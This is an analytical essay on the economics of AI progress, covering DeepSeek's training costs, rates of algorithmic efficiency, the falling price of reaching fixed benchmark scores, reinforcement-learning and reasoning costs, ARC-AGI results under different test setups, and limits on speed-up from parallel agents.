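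But DeepSeek spent more than $5.6 million to be able to make V3. That figure excludes earlier research and all the trial runs on designs, methods and data. It also counts the cost of renting chips, which is lower than the cost of owning them. At the H100's 2025 price, the 2,048 chips in the cluster would have cost about $53 million. Amodei put the price of the roughly 50,000 chips he attributed to the company at around $1 billion. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, so it benefited from the computation used for that model.

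Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than DeepSeek's V3. That is eleven times as many hours as V3 took, on better chips. DeepSeek's saving is real, but if Llama was as wasteful as the MIRI post's critic believed, the comparison overstates DeepSeek's lead over other efficient developers.

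DeepSeek's report presents the savings as "enabling us to further scale up the model size without additional overhead", not as a reason to spend less. In January 2025 the company released R1, which has the same number of parameters as V3 and further training in reasoning. The $5.6 million does not cover that further training. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) rates R1's reasoning as equal to that of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models designed to reason at length. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company had never been short of money but was short of advanced chips. Better training methods let such a company do more with the chips it has.

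OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes Amodei's view that V3 came close to US models 7 to 10 months older and was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He argues more generally that each improvement changes what money buys. If a method doubles efficiency, a developer can get 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Companies choose the better result because a smarter model is worth so much. He writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the savings are "poured back into making even smarter models".

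Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But his claim about reinvestment fits the spending record. If leading developers had kept the savings, their largest training runs would have become cheaper, yet the cost of the most expensive run rose from well under $100 million to about $400 million in a few years. A company can also reinvest in a different stage of training. GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

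### New abilities or cheaper copies

Over the long run, better training methods have clearly produced new capabilities. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At the low end of the range estimated by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM would have needed 485 times as much to match it, or about 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 100 times what GPT-4.5 took, and would cost around $40 billion at GPT-4.5's price per operation. At their central estimate, it would cost more than $250 billion. No developer could have paid that in 2023, so without better methods GPT-4's abilities would have arrived years later.

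Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thought better data was the most likely explanation. Some of that improvement came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so training methods don't explain all of it.

However, the fastest published rates mainly describe how soon others can match a level of capability that has already been reached. If a model cost $400 million to train and the required computation falls to a third each year, with nothing else changing, a rival can match the model a year later for $133 million. If the computation falls to a sixtieth, the rival needs less than $7 million, which many more companies and some universities could afford. Which rate is right therefore affects how quickly a dangerous ability could spread. But much of the faster rate comes from copying stronger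 models, which doesn't help the company that already has the strongest one.

A forecaster who multiplied the leading companies' computation by 60 a year would therefore greatly overestimate their next models. For the initial stage of training, the best-supported estimate is 2 to 3 times a year, provided training runs keep growing. The later stages may well add to this, but too few figures are public to say by how much.

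That condition also affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a plan for an international cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The plan warns that better methods could undermine the cap, since the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. If much of that fall happened only because training runs were growing, a cap would also slow the improvement in methods and remain effective for longer than the plan assumes. It would do less to slow gains from better data, which Patel and Han found even in very small runs.

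## Price of a fixed level of performance: the fall since 2023

Only a few companies pay to train large models and everyone else pays to run them, so the price of running a model that is good enough for a given job determines who can afford to use an ability once it exists. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report written for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023.

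### Finding the cheapest way to reach a score

The report uses five benchmarks in science, mathematics and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond (a PhD-level science exam), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and chess puzzles. Roodman and Emberson looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on each benchmark at each date. They compared different models and different settings of the same model, since many models let the user choose how long the model reasons.

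Suppose model A scores 80% at 20 cents a question. Model B scores 76% at 5 cents if it reasons at length, and 70% at 1 cent if it answers quickly. The price of a 75% score is then 5 cents. If a new model scores 77% at 2 cents a question the following month, the price drops to 2 cents, even if the sellers of A and B change nothing. A chart of the price over time therefore stays flat until somebody offers a cheaper way to reach the score, then drops abruptly.

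The 47% figure describes this staircase as a steady exponential fall:

price after n quarters = starting price × 0.53ⁿ

After four quarters, the price is 7.9% of its starting level. After eight quarters, a score that initially cost $1 per question costs about 0.6 cents.

The price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell much faster than this average. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The test has 198 questions, so the cost of taking it fell from about $59 to 8 cents. Roodman and Bye put the drop at 725-fold. At 47% a quarter, the price would have fallen only 45-fold in six quarters, to about 0.7 cents a question. The actual fall works out at 67% a quarter, or about 80-fold a year.

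### New scores get cheaper fastest

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. According to Roodman and Bye's figures, the price drops 66% a quarter at first (equivalent to 75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). If the rate slows steadily in between, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second.

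The first company to reach a score may be able to charge extra for it briefly, until competitors catch up. But newly reached scores also tend to be high, so it is hard to separate the effect of a score's age on price from the effect of its difficulty. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond results and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest-scoring group.

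The rate of decline also varied by subject. Prices fell by 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics and by 39% to 43% on puzzles from games. The fall is not always smooth. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. These are ratios of exponential rates, which are easier to picture as yearly price falls:

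| Technology | Period | AI's rate compared with it | Implied price fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2021–2026 | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 times as fast | 47% |
| Computation | 1940–2001 | 6 times as fast | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 times as fast | 13% |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 times as fast | 5% |

DNA sequencing, in other words, got as much cheaper in a year as AI now does in a quarter.

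The comparison is rough. The AI series covers five years, while the others cover between 21 and 81, and the rate over a long period is an average of fast and slow stretches. The AI figures before 2023 also rest on coarser evidence. Two models with equal scores on a science exam may also differ a good deal at other work, whereas a kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1973 as in 1892.

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and say their numbers "should not be read as exact". One reader of their summary pointed out that open-ended work also involves retries, checking, and a person who approves the result. If the cost of these steps falls slowly, the price of a finished job will fall much more slowly than the price of a test answer.

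### Why other estimates are lower or higher

Published estimates run from less than a twofold fall per year to a 900-fold one:

| Source | Fall per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 9× to 900× | Price per token at a fixed score, six benchmarks |
| CatalystNeuro | about 30× | Cost per task at a fixed level, year to August 2026 |
| Roodman | 13× | Cheapest way to reach a score, five benchmarks, since 2023 |
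| Gundlach and colleagues | 5× to 10× | Cost of running a test at a fixed score, April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Zhu | 1.7× | Posted price per token at fixed capability, whole market, January 2025 to July 2026 |

Epoch AI's 2025 study tracked the price per token but not the number of tokens per answer. Epoch AI found, for example, that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year, and warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that token prices alone can mislead. They ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task, and in 21.8% of pairwise comparisons the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was 22% higher, which implies that it used roughly five and a half times as many tokens.

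Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying prices by the tokens each model used on a test. For each benchmark they then fitted

log(price of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time

with the score on a logistic scale. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price among models with the same score. They mainly used models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics, with an interval from 5.3 to 26. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, they had only 13 data points, too few to rule out that prices had risen.

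Roodman's 13-fold rate lies inside the interval for mathematics and just above the interval for GPQA Diamond, so the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures make them appear. Roodman's data also include the large price drops of 2026, which came after Gundlach and colleagues stopped collecting prices.

Zhu measured how the price of a given capability changed across everything on sale, instead of at the cheapest seller, and found a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. This may be nearer to what an ordinary customer has seen, because most buyers don't switch to the cheapest adequate model each month. It leaves out discounts, however. Part of the fall in the minimum price may also come from a growing number of sellers. In Zhu's data, 14 models were above a middling level of capability in January 2025 and 268 were in July 2026, and the lowest of 268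 prices will usually be lower than the lowest of 14.

Zhu's data are less useful on the price of a completed task, and they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure. They don't establish that the price fell, but they use token counts from the summer of 2026 for all earlier months and cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest in the data behind Roodman's report.

Zhu's check for leaked test questions raises a greater concern for every estimate in the table. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed patterns consistent with models having trained on the questions. Without those six, the models ranked almost exactly as before, but the estimated price fall shrank from 40% to 29% a year, and the interval then included no fall. If cheap new models have seen a test's questions, their scores overstate their ability and make the price of that ability look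 lower than it is.

### Cheaper old records, more expensive new ones

Meanwhile, the price of running whichever model holds the record has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If the best model today costs $1 a question, matching its score a year from now might cost 10 cents a question, while running the new record holder might cost $5. Both trends can continue as long as better results take much more computation.

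In this example, the best answer available next year will cost 50 times as much as an answer of today's quality will cost by then. With the ranges Gundlach and colleagues found, the ratio would be between 15 and 180. Many customers therefore choose less capable models. Martindale (2026) reported in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models offered 90% of the leading models' capability at a sixth of the cost.

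At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues worry that such prices will restrict the best models to rich users and make testing too expensive for universities. Expensive tests also have some use as a preview, because at Roodman's average rate of price decline, a tester who spends 13 times as much per question as ordinary users can see roughly what those users will be able to afford a year later. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, treats the two trends in its title as a challenge for anyone preparing for abilities that are "around the corner".

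A separate dispute is whether long reasoning makes AI permanently expensive. On this question, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) stresses how quickly the cost of any given capability falls.

### What pushes prices down

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competing hosts should keep the price of such a model close to the cost of running it, so a fall in that price mostly reflects better technology. Among the best-value open models, prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on competition mathematics. Dividing by the yearly gain from cheaper chips leaves about 3-fold for algorithms. Whatever is left of the fall among all models, open and closed, can count as competition:

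| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| All three multiplied | 5.3× | 11.7× |

"Algorithms" here covers everything that reduces the computation needed to answer a question, including better training data. The figure also depends on which models are included. Across all open models, rather than only the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper chips alone.

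Much of the algorithmic gain probably comes from small models that learned from the outputs of larger ones. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic for each token. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, as new models went on sale, which fits this account. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its family, accounted for 43% of the September drop. The prices of models already on sale hardly moved. OpenAI hasn't said exactly how it trained its small models, so we can only guess how much of their quality comes from larger ones.

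Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in price. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, or by a factor of 1.8 over 18 months. Other causes must account for the remaining factor of about 400 in the 725-fold fall in the price of a fixed level of performance on GPQA Diamond.

Shorter answers could explain part of the fall in price. If a newer model reaches the same score with 2,000 tokens where an older one took 20,000, and each token costs a tenth as much, the answer costs a hundredth as much. Newer models often use more tokens when run to set a record score, but they may need fewer to match an old one.

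Lower profit margins reduce prices without any technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues noticed a sudden price drop among closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond. Open models showed no such drop, which suggests that competition caused it. Some companies may be selling at a loss. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, argued that investors are subsidizing users and that the curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

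The objection about subsidies is weaker than it sounds, because a constant subsidy doesn't change how fast the price falls. If companies always charged half of what an answer cost them, the price would fall as fast as the cost. Only a growing subsidy makes the price fall faster. A company that went from charging the full cost to charging half of it would lower the price by an extra factor of two, which is small compared with the average fall over two years, a factor of about 160.

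### Do falling prices produce new abilities?

A score has no price until some model reaches it, so forecasters can't use the trend in these prices to predict when a model will first solve problems that no model can solve today.

A level of performance is usually reached first and made cheaper later, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that it matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Even at Roodman and Bye's early rate of 66% a quarter, an 85% fall would take about five months, and GPT-6.2 Sol arrived sooner than that. The same generation also included a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI was improving on its best results while making its previous ones cheaper. When the same research does both, prices fall as capability rises without either causing the other.

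Cheaper models could still speed up later progress by bringing in money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that "lower prices lead to much more use" (quoted in Willison, 2025). CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people end up spending more on it. Spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price drops to a tenth, buying five times as much would halve revenue, while buying 25 times as much would multiply it by 2.5.

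Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, reports that the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. Customers therefore now supply a large part of the money for computation.

It is harder to show that falling prices attracted those customers. In Zhu's data, the average posted price of models on sale rose by about 7% a year, while their average capability rose a great deal. Sellers mostly offered better models at similar prices rather than the same models for less. New abilities may therefore have brought in much of the revenue that paid for the next round of training, and low prices may have helped.

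Cheaper inference also helps developers train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, the same budget pays for ten times as many attempts. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much faster models improve as a result.

A lower price mainly lets users run more copies of a model at once. Stewart cites an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents based on frontier models, or almost 2 billion based on a cheaper model. More agents may get more routine work done even if each is weaker, but they won't necessarily solve a problem that none of them can solve alone.

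The price trend is most useful for forecasting how soon an existing ability will spread. A task that costs $3,000 today would cost $3 after about 2.7 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, and after 4.3 years if they fall 5-fold. At the 40% annual decline that Zhu found for the whole market, it would take more than 13 years. The shorter times apply only if the buyer always switches to the cheapest adequate model and a good benchmark score carries over to the task.

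## Reasoning and speed: models that spend more to do more

The price of old abilities has fallen quickly, but developers have achieved many new ones by spending more on each answer. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. These models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

### How a model learns to reason at length

Developers start with a language model that already predicts text well and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or small pieces of software. Suppose the model attempts a problem 50 times and gets it right 10 times. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word choices in the 10 successful attempts more likely and those in the other 40 less likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. Habits that tend to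 lead to right answers, such as checking a sum or abandoning a dead end, become more common.

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a long chain of reasoning lets it do more arithmetic before it answers and build on intermediate results. But the user pays for every token. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and a version released four months later used about 23,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's price as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 23,000 tokens cost 92 cents, and a direct answer of 100 tokens costs 0.4 cents.

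In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of the extra length. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the ordinary model he assumed it came from. He first estimated what the reasoning model would score if it wrote no more than the older one, then added the gain from letting it write up to 30 times as much:

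| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier attributed the improvement about equally to training and to longer answers. They compared the models with reasoning switched off, but Ord points out that the newer model still wrote about twice as much as the older one. His figures cover only one pair of models, and the extra length would have been of little use without the training, but they show that most of the improvement came with a higher cost per answer.

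### Faster progress on the capabilities index

To compare progress before and after the change, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index at release. Scores rose by about 6 points a year across the ten record-setters without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They rose by 14 points a year across the 13 with reasoning, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

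The faster trend has held up as a forecast. Extended to mid-November 2026, it gives a score of about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, at the top of that interval, so if anything the forecast was too low.

DeepSeek's models give a more direct comparison, since R1 differs from V3 mainly in having further training in reasoning. V3 scored 133.1 on the index, and R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on its predecessor by a similar amount, 7.5 points. Both gains exceed a year of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year.

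However, a single step of that kind would lift the line without making it steeper. For the index to continue rising at 14 points a year, developers had to keep finding improvements, whether from more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better data. The trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

The timing also leaves some doubt about the cause. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the change of pace in April 2024, five months before o1. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that three of four measures had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.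 If this explanation is right, the faster trend applies mainly to the kinds of work developers train for, and forecasters should be careful about extending it to other kinds.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The best public record of both score and cost comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. A task in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly competition based on the tests.

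In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC Prize's benchmark at its highest setting, for about $3,000 a task. ARC Prize had to guess at the price because OpenAI hadn't yet put o3 on sale, and the guess may have been too low. By April 2025 ARC Prize had raised its estimate for a cheaper setting from $20 a task to $200, and Ord (2025) presumed that the estimate for the top setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000.

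ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles than the first version, though at least two ordinary members of the public solved each one. In November 2025 the competition's winning program scored 24% at 20 cents a task. ARC Prize reported the following month that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, which is about 14 points higher at 11 times the cost. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

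Cheap systems soon came close. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition's winner reached 91.25% on the private tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used an open model and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard after running for 12 hours on four modest Nvidia L4 chips. If each chip rents for a dollar an hour, the whole run costs $48, excluding the cost of training the open model. That is far less than o3 cost for a single, easier task two years before.

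ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, but no frontier model reached 1% at launch. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%, at a cost of more than $10,000.

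Part of the later rise came from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test. Its standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. A second setup, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long conversations. OpenAI had pressed for a similar setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly without those features.

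GPT-6 Astra's results from September 2026, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, show how much the setup matters. ARC Prize gives the cost of each whole run. The costs per game below assume that the test still had the 55 games on which Opus 4.8 ran:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $475 a game | 98.6%, $315 a game |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $678 | 98.4%, $330 |
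| High | 54.8%, $740 | 99.9%, $342 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $874 | 98.4%, $351 |
| Low | 17.5%, $694 | 98.0%, $387 |
| None | 35.2%, $905 | 96.7%, $426 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than on the standard setup at maximum reasoning. Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July therefore come from different setups as well as different models. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months.

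The higher reasoning settings in the table mostly cost less, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. A model that works out the rules early probably wastes fewer moves, and it has to process the game's history again on each move. More reasoning on one move can therefore reduce the computation for the whole game.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.7% at best and about 80% on the standard setup.

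### Efficiency as part of intelligence

Chollet gave his reason for measuring efficiency in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program may beat every human yet be unable to learn draughts. He therefore defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

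ARC Prize applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a system that can learn anything people can learn, using no more resources than they do. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost against score because ARC Prize considers solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources" part of intelligence. Plotting cost is also useful because readers can't tell from a score alone whether a program understands a puzzle or tries a vast number of answers.

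One test with ARC-AGI-3 supports Chollet's worry that skill can be bought. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software people had written for it and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if companies choose different ones, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

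Astra is more efficient than people in the number of actions it takes, but far less efficient in money. ARC Prize had tested about 500 people and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. At maximum reasoning with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. The human players received about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so a finished game cost under $18, about a nineteenth of the $342 in Astra's best run. The energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

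Chollet's definition concerns experience, so the number of actions a system takes fits it better than the monetary cost does. For a forecast of what AI can do at all, an expensive solution still counts. Learning efficiency could matter for that forecast too, if systems that learn new games quickly also cope better with unfamiliar work. But ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the world often lacks.

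### Will reasoning stay expensive?

Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning (RL) is a very inefficient way to turn computation into ability. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's AIME score against computation. Using 100 times as much computation to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

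Both lines are nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in computation adds about 30 points when used for answering and roughly half that when used for training. Raising the score from 20% to 80% through training alone would therefore take about 10,000 times the computation. Ord found a similar slope for o3, whose score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. He connects the small gains to how little the model learns from each long attempt.

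The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra computation because developers started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as a model's initial training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the computation used in initial training. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which developers would have to rely mainly on longer reasoning.

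Relying on longer reasoning instead of more training would change who bears the cost. Suppose a model costs $400 million to train and answers 100 billion questions, each costing one cent to run. Training adds 0.4 cents to each answer, and doubling the training budget adds another 0.4 cents. If the model instead reasons 30 times as long, each answer costs 30 cents to run, raising the total running cost from $1 billion to $30 billion. More customers would reduce the training cost per answer, but each answer would still cost 30 cents to run.

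In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks a related question about how agents' costs change as they take on longer tasks. If a task twice as long costs twice as much, an agent remains as cost-competitive with a human worker as before. Long tasks become uneconomic only if their costs grow faster than their length.

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied for Epoch AI in February 2026. He agreed that reinforcement learning often works by making longer answers useful, and that people pay heavily for the hardest tasks at first, but he mainly objected that the cost doesn't persist. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. Because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year at the same pace.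 Overall, Denain estimated that costs fall 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 when AI first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

He also thought Ord's 10,000-fold figure rested on too little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the charts had few points from which to estimate a slope. Better methods can also change the slope. In a small-scale study that Denain cites, one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another.

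Denain admitted that costs might start to fall more slowly. Very small models may never become good general agents, and models that learned from larger ones tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

Denain and Ord are partly answering different questions. Denain shows that a particular ability doesn't stay expensive for long. Ord is concerned with what developers must pay for the next ability, which can keep rising while existing abilities get cheaper. But lower prices also help with new abilities. If the price of a token halves, a user with a fixed budget can let the model reason twice as long, which would add about 9 points in the middle of the range, based on the slope of o1's chart.

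Ord's forecast of a slowdown fits events since October 2025 poorly. The record on the capabilities index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, about 19 points a year. Longer reasoning chains don't fully explain this rise. GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Each token cost two and a half times as much, so GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher for about the same total cost. On a broader index of tests, the higher price outweighed the saving in tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that index, and OpenAI cut the token price by 20%. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models also need fewer output tokens on demanding work. The companies publish too little about their training to show whether reinforcement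 learning became more efficient or the gains came from elsewhere.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Long reasoning takes time as well as money. A chain of 23,000 tokens would take about two and a half minutes on Nvidia's Vera Rubin system when it was lightly loaded and each user got 161 tokens a second. It would take 12 minutes when the system was heavily loaded and each user got 32 tokens a second. More chips let an operator run more chains at once, but they do much less to speed up a single chain, because each token depends on the ones before it.

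When time is limited, generating tokens faster can make a model more capable by leaving room for more reasoning. Frieder's team, which had 12 hours for ARC-AGI-2, sped up generation partly by having a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them together. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than any single one.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. With a 10,000-fold advantage, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and much cleverer, as people are cleverer than other animals. Bostrom thought that any of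 the three could eventually build the other two, but that they would be good at different things at first. Large numbers of minds help most when a problem splits into parts that separate workers can solve and check independently.

### What parallel work can and can't speed up

A rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 shows how much numbers can help. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers share the rest equally, then

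speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

A job might take one agent 100 days, ten of them spent on steps that must be done in order. A hundred agents could finish the other 90 days' work in 0.9 days, so the whole job would take 10.9 days. Even with unlimited agents it would take ten days, so adding agents can speed it up at most tenfold. A single agent that thinks ten times as fast would also finish in ten days, because it would do every step faster.

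Faster thinking has a limit of the same kind. Suppose five of the ten sequential days go on waiting for a laboratory experiment, which takes as long however fast the agents think:

| Who does the job | Days if all of it is thinking | Days if five are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 100 | 100 |
| 100 agents | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| One agent, ten times as fast | 10 | 14.5 |
| 100 agents, each ten times as fast | 1.1 | 5.6 |

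Numbers and speed together make the job 92 times as fast without the experiment and 18 times as fast with it. With the experiment, the job takes at least five days, however much computing power is used.

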